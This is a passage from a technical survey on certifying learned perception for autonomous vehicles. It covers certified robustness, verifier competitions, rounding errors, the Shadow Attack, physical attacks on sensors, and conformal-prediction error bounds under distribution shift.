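| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.14 | Lipschitz network, extra synthetic data | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 0.42 | Lipschitz network, extra synthetic data | 92.7% | 55.8% |
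| ImageNet | ℓ2, 0.14 | Lipschitz network | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | Lipschitz network | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet | ℓ2, 1.0 | Smoothing (2019) | 57% | 37% |

Robustness reduces accuracy in all of these. The ImageNet network trained for radius 1.0 is wrong on 59% of unaltered pictures, an error rate too high for a car. Smoothing still does better at that radius, though Cohen and colleagues measured it on only 500 images and each certificate has a small chance of being false. The attention layers that most large modern networks rely on have no finite Lipschitz constant. Transformers are built from these layers, and Brau and colleagues know of none certified at radii comparable to those of older designs.

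Verifiers have become strong. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest with 8 teams and 16 sets of problems in its main track. The 2026 contest had 13 programs and 24 sets. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of 3,373 problems. The runner-up, built in two months with Claude Code, an AI coding agent, solved 3,108. A problem counts as solved if the program either proves the property or finds a counterexample, and 1,182 of the winner's answers were counterexamples. Better verifiers let designers find fragile networks sooner, but they can't make those networks robust.

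### Rounding errors and wrong verdicts

Eight of the 13 programs in the 2026 contest returned at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. One newcomer had 955, which its author traced to a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples. The fourth-placed program had 94 and the winner had one. Bugs like these are one reason for verifiers to produce proofs that a separate, simpler program can check. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the contest.

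Rounding is harder to remove. Most proofs treat a network as a function on exact real numbers, but a computer stores each number to a limited precision and rounds after every operation. In common 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216 again. The result of a sum can therefore depend on the order of its terms, so two machines running the same network can get slightly different scores. Near a boundary between labels, that difference can change the label. The contest's organisers now judge counterexamples on one fixed version of the software, but they concede that this only makes borderline verdicts repeatable, not necessarily true on other machines.

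*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) shows that tiny rounding errors can invalidate certificates. Murray took a certifier that computes in exact arithmetic and whose code has been formally verified, and found inputs that violate its certificates once the network runs with rounding. An attacker who controls the network's weights can make the certifier issue false certificates for ordinary test images at standard radii. The certifier's proof is correct, but it applies to the network computed with real numbers, not to the rounded version the computer runs. To fix this, Murray bounds how far the rounded scores can depart from the exact ones anywhere in the perturbation ball, and subtracts that bound from the margin. Dean and colleagues made the same repair when they replaced the true state with an estimate.

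### Errors that someone chooses

Earlier sections described limits such as "at most one image in 10,000 gives an error above half a metre". Such a limit is an average over the images a camera happens to capture. It gives no guarantee against an attacker, who needs only one bad case and can search for it. Brau and colleagues write that harmful changes are fairly easy to compute but rarely occur by chance unless they are large.

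The reason is geometric. Suppose an image lies at a distance of 1 from a flat boundary beyond which the label is wrong. An attacker who knows the direction to the boundary needs a change of size 1. A random change of that size is spread over 150,528 directions, and typically only about 1/388 of it points towards the boundary. Random noise a hundred times as large, enough to make the picture very grainy, still crosses the boundary only about once in 19,000 tries. A tester who added that noise could accurately report an error rate of 0.005%, even though the attacker could cause an error every time with a change a hundredth of the size.

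Smoothing uses the same geometry in reverse. It works out how near the boundary is from the error rate under large random noise, and the result is exact when the boundary is flat. An average can therefore bound a worst case, but only if the defender controls the noise and the attacker stays inside the ball.

Certified accuracy takes the worst case over changes to an image but an average over images. With a certified accuracy of 81.7%, an attacker who must accept whatever image comes along will fail at least 81.7% of the time, give or take sampling error in the test set, but one who can wait for a suitable image will choose from the remaining 18.3%. Cohen and colleagues also point out that an attacker who stays inside the ball can push a smoothed classifier's vote among noisy copies close to even, so that the program declines to answer. This avoids a wrong label, but it is still a problem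 for a car that needs to recognize a stop sign.

### The Shadow Attack

The results so far apply to attackers who respect the bound. *Breaking certified defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduces the Shadow Attack, which ignores the bound. It searches for a change that is large in the norm but hard for a person to notice, and that moves the image far inside a region that the classifier gives a wrong label.

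The attack starts from an ordinary picture and adjusts a change δ to it step by step. One part of its objective rewards the wrong label. Against smoothing, it averages this reward over 400 noisy copies, so that nearly all of them get the same wrong label and p is high. Three penalties keep the change inconspicuous. The first discourages abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, the second limits the average change in each colour, and the third keeps the changes to red, green and blue similar. The result resembles soft shadows across the scene, hence the attack's name. In one example, the altered picture still shows a black swan, but the certified classifier labels it a hook.

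On CIFAR-10, the wrong labels received larger certificates than the right ones. With σ = 0.5, the average certified radius was 0.65 for attacked images and 0.47 for natural ones, and attacked images also had the larger average at the three other noise levels. The version of the attack that can treat the colours slightly differently succeeded on every image for which the classifier gave an answer. The ImageNet results were more mixed, although Ghiasi and colleagues claim larger radii throughout. At σ = 0.25 the averages were nearly equal, 0.31 for attacked images and 0.30 for natural ones, but at σ = 1.0 they were 0.64 and 1.04. To save computation, Ghiasi and colleagues tried only ten of the 999 possible wrong labels on ImageNet, which may explain part of the difference.

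They also attacked networks trained with interval bounds. At an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, about a third of the attacked images received a wrong label with a certificate, while only about 28% of natural images received a correct label with one. For these networks, then, a certificate was no evidence that the label was right.

Every certificate was correct. Each proved that all images within the radius of the altered picture get the same label, but the original picture was outside that radius. Mangal, Leino and colleagues later proved that if a system answers only when it has a certificate for the image it is given, then no image it answers is an attack. Their proof makes the dependence on the bound explicit, because it requires the unaltered image to lie within the radius, "since our adversary is norm-bounded". The Shadow Attack violates that assumption, so the conclusion no longer holds.

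### Stickers and lasers

Someone standing beside a road can change the scene or the signal that reaches a sensor, even though they can't edit pixels. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) lists earlier physical attacks, including patterned glasses and T-shirts that defeated face recognition and stickers that made a vehicle's classifier read stop signs as speed limit signs. Other researchers have fired well-timed laser pulses at lidar, a sensor that measures distance by timing reflected light, and made it report nonexistent obstacles or miss real ones.

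The success of attacks on whole vehicles varies widely with distance, angle, light and the particular model. Attacks that fool a research network in the laboratory have often failed against commercial cars, which combine many images before they act, though a few have worked reliably on particular systems. Designers have no usable error rate because the rate depends on who is attacking and how hard they try.

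These attacks are far outside the balls in the table above. Suppose a sticker covers 50 × 50 pixels, about 5% of a 224 × 224 image, and changes each value there by half the full range. The change has an ℓ2 size of about 43, or 37 times the radius of 1.16 worked out earlier. To stay within that radius, the sticker could change each value by little more than three steps in 255, which is too small a change to print. False lidar points add measurements that did not exist, so they are not small changes to existing ones.

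A sticker on the back of a trailer can also affect every image for as long as the car follows the trailer. In the braking example, about 17 bad images in a row were enough for a collision.

### Whether norm-bounded certificates are worth having

Mangal and colleagues concede that the practical impact of this work is unclear, since companies deploy networks they know to be fragile and hardly anyone uses certified defences. They still defend the research, on two main grounds.

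There are two arguments for certifying a network against tiny input changes. The first is that withstanding them is a minimum requirement, because a network that changes its answer when every input value moves by 0.003 must be relying on something no person would consider relevant to the label. The second is that, for years, researchers proposed defences that held against known attacks and then fell to better ones. A certificate ends this cycle because it covers every change within its bound, including those from attacks nobody has invented yet.

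Critics say the norm-bounded attacker is too strong because he can set every pixel separately, which requires control of the data inside the car. They also say he is too weak because real changes are not small in any norm. If dusk darkens every value by a tenth of the full range, the image moves by about 39 in the ℓ2 norm, which is 33 times the certified radius of 1.16, but every driver would still recognise the sign. A change that is small in the norm can also alter the correct answer. Painting out a distant pedestrian who occupies 5 × 10 pixels and differs from the background by 0.09 in each value changes the image by only 1.1. A certificate with radius 1.16 would then guarantee that the network gives the same answer whether the pedestrian is there or not.

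Mangal and colleagues exclude cases of the second kind by assuming that images with different correct labels lie at least two radii apart, and they cite evidence that this holds for standard image datasets. Those datasets mostly show one large object per image, so the evidence may not carry over to road scenes. Mangal and colleagues answer the complaint about weakness by saying that nobody can write down what it means for two images to look alike to a person. A second network could judge the likeness, but an attacker could fool both networks at once, whereas one can at least prove theorems about a norm.

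The minimum-requirement argument seems partly right, because failing the test is informative. Passing it is much less informative, as the Shadow Attack's certified swan illustrates. Certificates do end the cycle of attack and defence inside the ball, but attackers moved outside it within about a year of Cohen and colleagues' theorem.

### Certificates for rotations, weather and patches

Some researchers have replaced the norm ball with sets of changes that a camera is more likely to encounter, such as rotations. They describe a rotation by its angle and prove that the label stays the same for all angles up to a limit. The mathematics of norm balls still applies, because the attacker now chooses one bounded number, the angle, instead of 150,528 pixel values.

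The limits can be very small. In one set of problems from the 2026 contest, a camera moves forwards or turns in a room, with ranges such as 0.00001 metres and 0.00025 degrees. A car at 10 metres per second travels 0.00001 metres in a millionth of a second. Part of the difficulty is that the verifier receives a separate range for each pixel, covering every value the pixel takes during the movement, and these ranges don't record that all the pixels change together. The example with u and v lost its certificate for the same reason.

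Unlike rotation, weather has no simple formula, so a second network usually generates the changes. In one contest problem, one network distorts handwritten digits and another classifies them. The verifier treats the two as a single network whose input is the kind and amount of distortion. Another problem uses a network that generates camera images of a vehicle at a chosen distance. A certificate of this kind for fog or rain would cover every version of that weather that the generating network can produce. Whether those versions include real fog or rain is an empirical question, which a later section discusses along with other natural shifts in data.

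For patches, a common method labels the image many times, each time using only a narrow vertical band, and takes a vote. An image 224 pixels wide has 224 bands, counting those that wrap around the edge. If each band is 19 pixels wide, a 50-pixel-wide patch can touch at most 68 of them. Each of these could switch from the winning label to the runner-up, so a lead of more than 136 votes proves that no such patch can change the result, whatever its pattern or position. *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models* (Levine and Feizi, 2022) certifies a softer version of this idea, in which an attacker may change a few pixels completely and others slightly, with slight changes counting for less against the attacker's limit.

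A patch certificate allows changes of any strength, which a norm ball does not, but it still limits the patch's size and usually assumes that there is only one patch. The limit is in pixels, so a sticker on a real object can exceed it as a car approaches, and the certificate then no longer applies. A sticker that is 50 pixels wide when the car is 20 metres away is 100 pixels wide at 10 metres.

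## Where the number for the bound comes from

A barrier filter needs an error bound ε, and a patch certificate needs the patch's maximum size. Theorems about the controller or the classifier don't supply these numbers. Setting a limit on an attacker requires judging what the attacker might do. For ordinary perception errors, designers can collect data and derive a bound from it in several ways.

### The largest error in a test set

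The simplest method is to measure the perception system's error on n labelled cases and use the largest as ε. This gives a guarantee if the test cases and the next case are exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability does not depend on their order. Independent cases from one unchanging source are exchangeable. The next error is then no more likely than any other to be the largest of the n + 1, so it exceeds ε with probability at most 1/(n + 1). For 1,000 test images this limit is about 0.1%, or one image every 100 seconds from a camera that takes ten a second.

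That figure is an average over all the test sets the designers might have drawn. If the images are independent, about one in 20 test sets of 1,000 images will by chance contain so few large errors that more than 0.3% of future images have errors above the set's maximum. The argument also doesn't limit how large those errors can be.

Engineers can multiply the maximum by a safety factor, but how much this helps depends on the tail of the error distribution. Suppose one error in 1,000 exceeds ε. Doubling ε reduces that to fewer than one in a billion if the errors follow a normal distribution, but only to one in 4,000 if the probability of exceeding a given size falls with the square of that size. Engineers can seldom tell which case applies from a thousand test images.

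### Smoothness and nearby data

A test-set maximum is one number for every state. Dean and colleagues propose a bound that varies with the state x and depends on how much training data lies near it:

‖e(x)‖ ≤ Lγ + σ/√m(x)

Here m(x) is the number of training examples whose true states lie within distance γ of x. The formula comes from an estimator that averages the labels of the training images most similar to the new one. Those images show slightly different states, which shifts the average by at most Lγ, where L describes how smoothly images and states vary together. The labels are also noisy, and averaging m(x) of them reduces the noise by a factor of √m(x).

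With L = 1, γ = 0.1 m and σ = 2 m, the bound is 2.1 m with one nearby example, 0.5 m with 25 and 0.3 m with 100. A smaller γ shrinks the first term but leaves fewer nearby examples, which increases the second. Designers can also use the formula to decide how much data to collect. If the filter tolerates an error of ē at some state, they need more than σ²/(ē − Lγ)² examples near that state, so they need the most data where the filter tolerates the least error.

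The bound is only as reliable as the values of L and σ. Dean and colleagues connect it to a proof for the averaging estimator. The proof holds with high probability at any one fixed state, and they note that extending it to all states at once is not trivial. For other learned estimators, including neural networks, they adopt the formula as a simplified model. The proof's stated assumptions restrict only the mean and variance of the label noise, but the way its σ depends on the failure probability also requires light tails. If labels occasionally have huge errors, a single bad label can make an average of 25 inaccurate. The smoothness assumption also doesn't cover changes in lighting.

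### Perception contracts

The perception contracts of Sayan Mitra's group also let the permitted error vary with the state, and they tie it to the safety proof. A contract is a map M that assigns to each true state x a set M(x) of outputs that the perception system may produce there. Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define it by two conditions:

- Conformance: for every state in a stated range and every environment in a stated set, the system's actual output lies in M(x).
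- Correctness: the vehicle meets its specification whenever perception returns values from M(x), whichever values those are.

If conformance and correctness both hold, the real vehicle meets its specification. Larger sets make conformance easier to achieve but correctness harder. A program can prove correctness, but researchers can only check conformance on data.

Li and colleagues tried this on a simulated aircraft that uses a camera to land, starting 2.3 km from touchdown. They sampled aircraft states together with levels of ambient light and angles of the sun. One regression fitted the centre of each set M(x), and a second fitted a radius large enough to contain a chosen share of the outputs. To relate the share p̂ observed in n samples to the true share p, they used Hoeffding's inequality, which gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

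p ≥ p̂ − √(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

For a gap of 1% and δ = 0.1%, this requires about 34,500 samples, and they took 40,000. Whenever the analysis found that the aircraft might leave its approach corridor, the method removed the lighting conditions in which perception was worst, split the set of starting positions and fitted a new contract. After 12 rounds the correctness proof succeeded. One of the removed conditions, which a designer could easily have overlooked, had nearly normal ambient light but a sun angle that made the runway too bright for the network to find its markings. Eight of ten simulated landings in the removed conditions violated the specification.

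The final contract contained 92.4% of the sampled outputs, but the theorem requires it to contain all of them. The inequality also assumes that the contract was chosen before the samples were drawn, whereas the method fits and scores the contract on the same samples. Better evidence comes from 30 new landings in the permitted lighting, where 98.6% of about 30,000 outputs lay inside the contract. On average, 14 outputs per landing still fell outside it, and the proof does not cover a landing with even one such output. All 30 landings met the specification, although one left the computed reachable region. Li and colleagues add that the conformance figure applies only while states and lighting follow the sampled distribution.

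Conformance failures also seem to matter when a controller relies on the contract. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* uses a contract in reverse. A learned model infers the set of states that could have produced each output, and the controller acts on the riskiest one. This restored safety in 33 of 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios that had been unsafe, and the paper suggests that imperfect conformance may explain the other 12.

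Some perception systems give a yes or no instead of a measurement, so their errors have no size to bound. Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025) handle an obstacle detector of this kind in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*. They divide the car's states into cells and give each cell an interval that should contain the true probability of detection. The interval allows for the limited number of samples and for how the probability changes within a cell, which they estimate with a logistic regression. A program then computes the lowest probability of safety consistent with the intervals. They prove that with high probability this result does not overstate safety, and it did not in simulated emergency braking with the detector YOLO11. Like other models of this type, theirs lets the chance of a miss depend on the current state but not on earlier misses, so it may not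 cover cases such as low sun blinding the detector for several seconds.

### Conformal prediction

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, describe a method whose guarantees hold for a finite number of cases without any assumption about the shape of the error distribution. Conformal prediction generalises the test-set maximum. Designers set aside n labelled cases, the calibration set, which they have not used for training. They give each case a score that is larger when the system is more wrong, such as the size of the error in metres. They then choose a miscoverage level α, the fraction of future errors that may exceed the bound, and sort the scores. The bound is the k-th smallest, where

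k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉

and the brackets mean rounding up. If the n calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable, the next score is equally likely to take any rank among the n + 1. The probability that it is no larger than the k-th smallest calibration score is therefore at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. This probability is the coverage. The test-set maximum is the case k = n.

With n = 1,000 and α = 1%, (n + 1)(1 − α) is 990.99, so the bound is the 991st smallest calibration error, and nine errors are larger. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 600 a minute, and the errors on about 6 of them will exceed the bound.

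A much smaller α requires far more calibration data. If k = n + 1, no calibration score is large enough and the bound is infinite. A finite bound needs n ≥ 1/α − 1, which is 99 cases for an α of 1% and 999,999 for an α of one in a million. At ten images a second, 999,999 images are about 28 hours of labelled driving, and the bound would still fail about once every 28 hours.

Those 28 hours would probably not meet the assumption anyway. Consecutive images are nearly identical, so a thousand images from one 100-second clip reveal little about other roads. They are exchangeable with later images only if every ordering of the whole collection is equally likely, which is false if the clip is from noon and the later images are from dusk. Exchangeability makes assumptions about the distribution's shape unnecessary, but it is itself a strong assumption.

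### Coverage of what, on average

A bound that holds for 99% of images may fail in nearly every drive. If the failures were independent, only about 1 in 400 one-minute drives would have none. Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, therefore score whole runs. Each calibration run's score is its largest error at any sampled moment, and the conformal formula gives a bound based on these scores. With probability at least 1 − α, the error in a new run then stays within the bound at every sampled moment. Errors within a run may depend on one another in any way, which removes the problem of near-identical images. But each run counts as a single case, so 99% coverage needs at least 99 runs. The bound is also larger, because it must contain the largest error in nearly every run.

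The error can also grow between samples. Jahanshahi and Chen assume that it grows no faster than L times its current size plus a constant w. A bound r at one sample then becomes

re^{LΔt} + (w/L)(e^{LΔt} − 1)

by the next sample, a time Δt later. With r = 0.5 m, L = 1 per second, w = 1 m/s and samples a tenth of a second apart, the bound rises to 0.66 m. Their guarantee for the whole run thus needs valid values for L and w as well as exchangeable runs.

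Coverage is also an average over calibration sets. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) shows that the spread of the achieved coverage depends only on α and n, not on the system or its errors. With the example's 1,000 images and α of 1%, nine in ten calibration sets give a true miscoverage between about 0.5% and 1.6%, in the limit of many future cases. A team whose set gives 1.6% sees more than 9 bad images a minute, even though it followed the procedure correctly.

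Designers can choose a higher rank to guard against an unrepresentative calibration set. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (Cherenson and Panagou, 2026) uses the binomial distribution to find the smallest rank for which the bound has the desired coverage with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of calibration set. This requires the cases to be independent, a stricter condition than exchangeability. For 1,000 cases, α = 1% and δ = 5%, the method selects the 996th smallest score instead of the 991st. If α is one in a million and δ is still 5%, a finite bound needs about 3 million cases. *Differentiable Optimization Layered Safety-Critical Control for Risk-Aware Navigation via Conformal Prediction* (2026) applies a guarantee of the same form to a robot's obstacle detector.

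Neither guarantee applies to a particular situation. Suppose 95% of images show daylight and 5% show dusk, and the error exceeds the bound on 0.2% of the daylight images and 16% of the dusk images. The total is about 1%, as promised, but a car driving at dusk gets 96 images a minute with errors above the bound. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) devotes a chapter to conditional coverage. Designers can calibrate daylight and dusk separately, but they have to identify those conditions beforehand and have data for each.

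### Bounding the shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data used to compute a bound and the data the system receives in use. Robust versions of conformal prediction allow for a shift by assuming that its size is limited. In *When Environments Shift*, Rahaman, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) add a correction to the ordinary bound that grows with r, the largest distance the score distribution is assumed to move. The coverage then holds for every score distribution within r of the original.

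How this works depends on the measure of distance. One common measure, total variation, is the largest change in the probability of any event. If it is at most 0.5 percentage points, the share of errors that exceed a given bound can rise by at most that much, so a bound calibrated for 99.5% coverage still covers at least 99%. If it may be 1 point or more, no finite bound guarantees 99% coverage, because the extra 1% of errors could be of any size. Another measure, the Lévy–Prokhorov distance, allows every score to move by up to a fixed amount and a small fraction to change arbitrarily. Sets based on the Wasserstein distance, which a later section covers, limit how much probability moves and how far.

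Each version replaces an unknown ε with an unknown r. To estimate r, designers need labelled data from the new conditions, and if they had plenty of it they could calibrate directly. Rahaman and colleagues reduce the problem by having the vehicle observe something that causes the shift, such as traffic density. A generative model trained on varied conditions produces synthetic calibration data for the current density, so r only has to cover the gap between the synthetic and real data. That gap should be smaller than the whole shift, but its size is still an assumption.

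Researchers can easily skip this step and still claim a guarantee. In *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control*, Beirami and Islam (2026) calibrated a predictor of an F-16's airspeed in normal simulated flight with α = 30%. They then used its error bound in a shield and tested it with a different aerodynamic model, added noise, delays and a sudden change of target speed. In the hardest test, the aircraft met its specification in 19 of 20 runs with the conformal shield, 15 with a simpler shield and 12 with none. Beirami and Islam describe this as a strong probabilistic safety guarantee under distribution shift. But their calibration procedure lists the robust correction as optional and they give no value for r, so the guarantee covers only normal flight, though the 19 successes are a good test result.

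### When the margin changes its own data

The controller causes some shifts. Suppose designers calibrate a camera on a car that stops 2.5 metres from obstacles and find that they need a larger ε. The larger margin makes the car stop further away, where distances are harder to judge, so the errors used to set the new ε no longer represent the errors the camera will make. Collecting new data changes ε again.

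*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which this makes a system unsafe. The errors are in the model of motion rather than in perception, but the margin works the same way. The system must keep x at or above 0. The designers' model is ẋ = u, while the true system obeys ẋ = −(1 + x)u. For calibration, they apply a constant input u = −1 for one second from random starting points between 0 and 1. The state rises, so every run is safe, and a bound of about 6.2 on the model error covers 90% of the runs.

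They build a barrier filter with this margin and a gain of 1. The input must be at least 6.2 − x to be safe in the model. In the true system, a positive input pushes x down, so the state leaves the safe set within an eighth of a second from every starting point. The stronger input also raises the model error to more than 12. The bound held in 90% of the calibration runs but fails in every run of the controller built on it, and a larger margin would only make the failure happen sooner. A model with the input's sign wrong is an extreme case, but the conformal prediction guarantee did hold for the calibration controller.

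The simplest remedy is to recalibrate after each change. *Neural Barriers* (2026) empties its calibration set whenever it updates its learned model and refills it from new data. But under the standard formula, a bound with 1% miscoverage stays infinite until 99 new cases have arrived, and the vehicle needs a finite margin in the meantime.

Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, instead calculate how much a change of plan could increase the errors. In their example, a car predicts the path of a pedestrian who reacts to it. The car starts with a safely large radius around the predicted path, say 2 metres. It drives many times with the same plan and uses the pedestrian's actual paths to calibrate a new radius, say 1.2 metres. Before adopting a bolder plan, it adds to this radius the most that the pedestrian's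 path could move in response. If the path moves by at most 0.5 metres for each unit of change in the car's controls, and the new plan differs by at most 0.6 units, the next radius is 1.2 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.5 metres. The car then repeats the cycle with the new plan.

Each plan in the sequence keeps its guarantee, which is a real advance on calibrating only once. But the figure of 0.5 metres comes from Lipschitz constants for the pedestrian's behaviour, and a tiny change in the car's speed may determine whether an undecided pedestrian steps out or waits. The first radius must also be valid before there is any data to support it. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues suggest choosing one large enough for any permissible plan, which is the kind of worst-case bound that conformal prediction was supposed to replace.

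Later work needs less data. The 2025 method applies a Hoeffding correction to the quantile, so with α = 1% and δ = 5% it needs about 15,000 runs of each plan. Cherenson and Panagou use a binomial rank instead, which needs 299 runs. They apply the same cycle to teams of robots, with one score for a whole mission, and can allow a set number of robots to exceed their limits. Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues (2026) extend the cycle to barrier filters by limiting how far the model error may grow at each update. Both methods still need a trustworthy limit on how strongly the errors respond to a change in the margin.

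*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) avoids that limit where the system chooses its actions at random with known probabilities, as a language model chooses words. The method starts from a policy known to be safe and a new one optimised for performance. The new policy may make any action at most β times as likely as the safe policy does, and calibration data from the safe policy determine how large β can be. Since the system can compute both probabilities, the shift caused by changing the policy can be calculated exactly. The guarantee then requires a safe starting policy and an unchanged environment. It does not carry over directly to a barrier filter, which returns a single input for each estimate. If the old and new filters return different inputs, data from the old one contain no examples of what the new one will do.

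## How often the bounds hold for learned perception

Designers estimate an error bound from existing data, but the deployed system encounters obstacles, weather and roads that may differ from those in the data. Researchers have measured how perception errors change under different conditions, mostly in simulation or on recorded drives.

### Unfamiliar obstacles

Yun and Azizan (2025), in *ATOM-CBF*, tested a barrier filter on obstacles absent from the perception network's training data. In their first test, a simulated model racing car used lidar to avoid one stationary obstacle. A neural network turned each scan, a list of 1,080 distances, into an estimate of the obstacle's distance and its direction relative to the car's heading. They trained the network on circles 0.2 to 1 metre across, then tested it on squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5 to 2 metres. A separate controller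 steered straight for a goal behind the obstacle, so only the filter could prevent a crash.

This filter had no margin for perception error. The car reached its goal in every run with circles, but with the unfamiliar shapes it hit the obstacle in 18% of 1,000 runs and got stuck in another 18.4%. The second test used a simulated four-legged robot with a camera. Its network had learned from high-contrast scenes of a sphere, but the test scenes showed a cube in washed-out light that imitated dense fog. Collisions rose from 2% of 100 trials to 97%.

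Both changes were drastic, so the figures show how badly a filter can fail outside its training conditions, but not how often a working robot would meet such conditions. Yun and Azizan also did not test Dean and colleagues' fixed margin on the same obstacles, so we can't tell how many of these collisions, if any, a constant ε would have prevented.

### A margin that follows uncertainty

Their remedy is a margin that grows when an uncertainty score for the input suggests the network's output is unreliable. They tried two scores. The first is high when an ensemble of five networks, trained from different random starting points, produces conflicting estimates. The second, SCOD, needs only one network. It stores a compressed summary of how the network's outputs on training data depend on its weights, and gives a high score to inputs for which that dependence looks different.

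Calibration divides the error on each familiar example by its uncertainty score and keeps the largest ratio, φ, separately for distance and direction. In use, each margin is its φ times the current score. With SCOD, φ for distance was 0.0369 and the average familiar scan scored 4.28, so the distance margin was about 0.16 metres. Unfamiliar scans scored about 2.5 times as high, so their margin was about 0.39 metres. The filter then combines the distance and direction margins into a single ε, which it uses in the measurement-robust barrier condition.

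No theorem guarantees that the largest ratio on circles is also an upper bound for stars. Yun and Azizan acknowledge this and offer only "empirical safety assurances". They also note that a conformal guarantee would not apply, because the new scans do not come from the calibration distribution.

Neither version of the filter had a collision in 1,000 lidar runs or 100 camera trials. Those results are compatible with true collision rates of up to about 0.3% for lidar and 3% for the camera. The car reached its goal in 96.1% of the lidar runs with SCOD but stalled in 66.3% with the ensemble, even though the ensemble was slightly better at telling unfamiliar scans from familiar ones. The ensemble's scores often rose tenfold or more, which widened the distance margin from about 0.18 metres to 1.8 metres or more.

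Yun and Azizan also measured how often the margin covered the error across all time steps. The SCOD margin covered the distance error at 20.6% of time steps and the direction error at 54.4%. For the ensemble, the figures were 70.3% and 99.99%. The combined ε that the SCOD filter used is only 11% larger than its distance margin, so the error probably exceeded ε at most time steps, yet all the SCOD runs avoided a collision.

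This is partly because coverage also counts harmless errors, such as estimates that place the obstacle too near. In addition, the filter only had to stop the car from pointing at the obstacle, so even a large distance error changes little once the car has turned well away.

A system can also crash despite high coverage if the few images whose errors exceed the bound come one after another, so measuring coverage can't replace measuring safety.

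The good result with SCOD depended on discarding calibration data. Before computing φ, Yun and Azizan removed about 15% of the examples, those with unusually high or low uncertainty scores. Some of these were confident mistakes, with very low scores but sizeable errors, which are the errors an uncertainty-based margin handles worst. Without this removal, φ for distance more than doubled and the car reached its goal in only 28.3% of runs.

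### Night, fog and unusual traffic

Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, measured how well a limit on missed objects holds on real road images. An object detector gives each possible object a confidence score and reports those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold finds more real objects but produces more false alarms. They chose the threshold using a method related to conformal prediction that limits the average fraction of objects missed per image, and set that limit at 20%.

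A threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28% to 36% of objects at night. Calibrating separately for night brought misses within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image. On a second set of images, a single threshold for all weather missed 25.1% of objects in fog, and its miss rate exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random splits of the data into calibration and test halves. Separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept misses between 18.8% and 19.4%, with at most 6.2 false alarms per image.

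The separate thresholds passed a fairly easy test, since the calibration and test images came from the same small collection. A car would also have to identify the current weather, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried could not identify fog. Even when it holds, a 20% limit allows the detector to miss one object in five.

Two other studies report similar findings in less detail. *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?* (2026) compares clear weather, fog, rain and night, and finds detection least stable at night. In one night scene, the detector found a nearby vehicle but missed pedestrians and buses around it. *Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (2026) reports that conformal bounds work less well in practice when moved from one set of driving images to another, because the move breaks exchangeability.

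A change of conditions can greatly increase one kind of error while barely affecting another. *SIREN-Bench* (2026) tests detectors trained on nuScenes, a widely used collection of recorded drives, in traffic disturbed by an emergency vehicle. Average position errors were 0.55 to 0.57 metres, small enough for the benchmark to count the vehicles as correctly located. Average velocity errors exceeded 3.1 metres per second, far above the usual values on nuScenes. After a check for mistakes in units or axes, *SIREN-Bench* concludes that the velocity errors are real and probably arise because the training data contained few queues that stop and start around a fast vehicle. A certificate for a car that follows traffic usually needs bounds on both position and velocity errors, and an audit of position alone would have missed this failure.

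### The shape of the errors

Many perception systems assume that errors follow a normal (Gaussian) distribution. A common alternative is the Student-t distribution, which looks similar in the middle but has heavier tails. Its parameter ν controls how heavy they are. For large x, the probability that an error exceeds x falls roughly as x^−ν, so with ν = 5, errors larger than 2x are about 32 times rarer than errors larger than x. As ν grows, the distribution approaches the normal one.

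Klushyn, Rivero Sesma and colleagues (2026), in *From Keypoints to Predictive Distributions*, compared normal and Student-t distributions on networks that locate body joints in photographs of people. Each network predicts a position for each joint, and an added component predicts how uncertain that position is. For 99 nominal coverage levels, from 1% to 99%, they compared the level with the fraction of true positions that fell inside the predicted region. With normal distributions, coverage was wrong by about 5.5 to 6.6 percentage points on average across four networks. With Student-t distributions, it was wrong by 0.2 to 0.6 points.

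When a normal distribution is fitted to heavy-tailed data, a few huge errors typically widen it, so its bounds contain too many of the moderate errors and still too few of the largest. Many large errors in this experiment came from networks that confused a person's left and right legs. This mistake produces an error about as large as the distance between the legs, however precisely the network locates each one.

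Klushyn and colleagues trace part of the tail to the training objective. These networks learn by maximising a similarity score of the form exp(−r²/2), where r is the error scaled to the size of the person and the type of joint. Training then corrects an error with a strength proportional to r·exp(−r²/2), which is 0.61 for an error of 1, 0.03 for an error of 3 and 0.00002 for an error of 5. With a squared-error objective, the correction would instead grow with the error. Training therefore refines predictions that are nearly right but hardly corrects those that are far off. Designers often choose such objectives to stop a few bad labels from dominating training, but a certificate that assumes normally distributed errors then relies on a property that training did little to produce.

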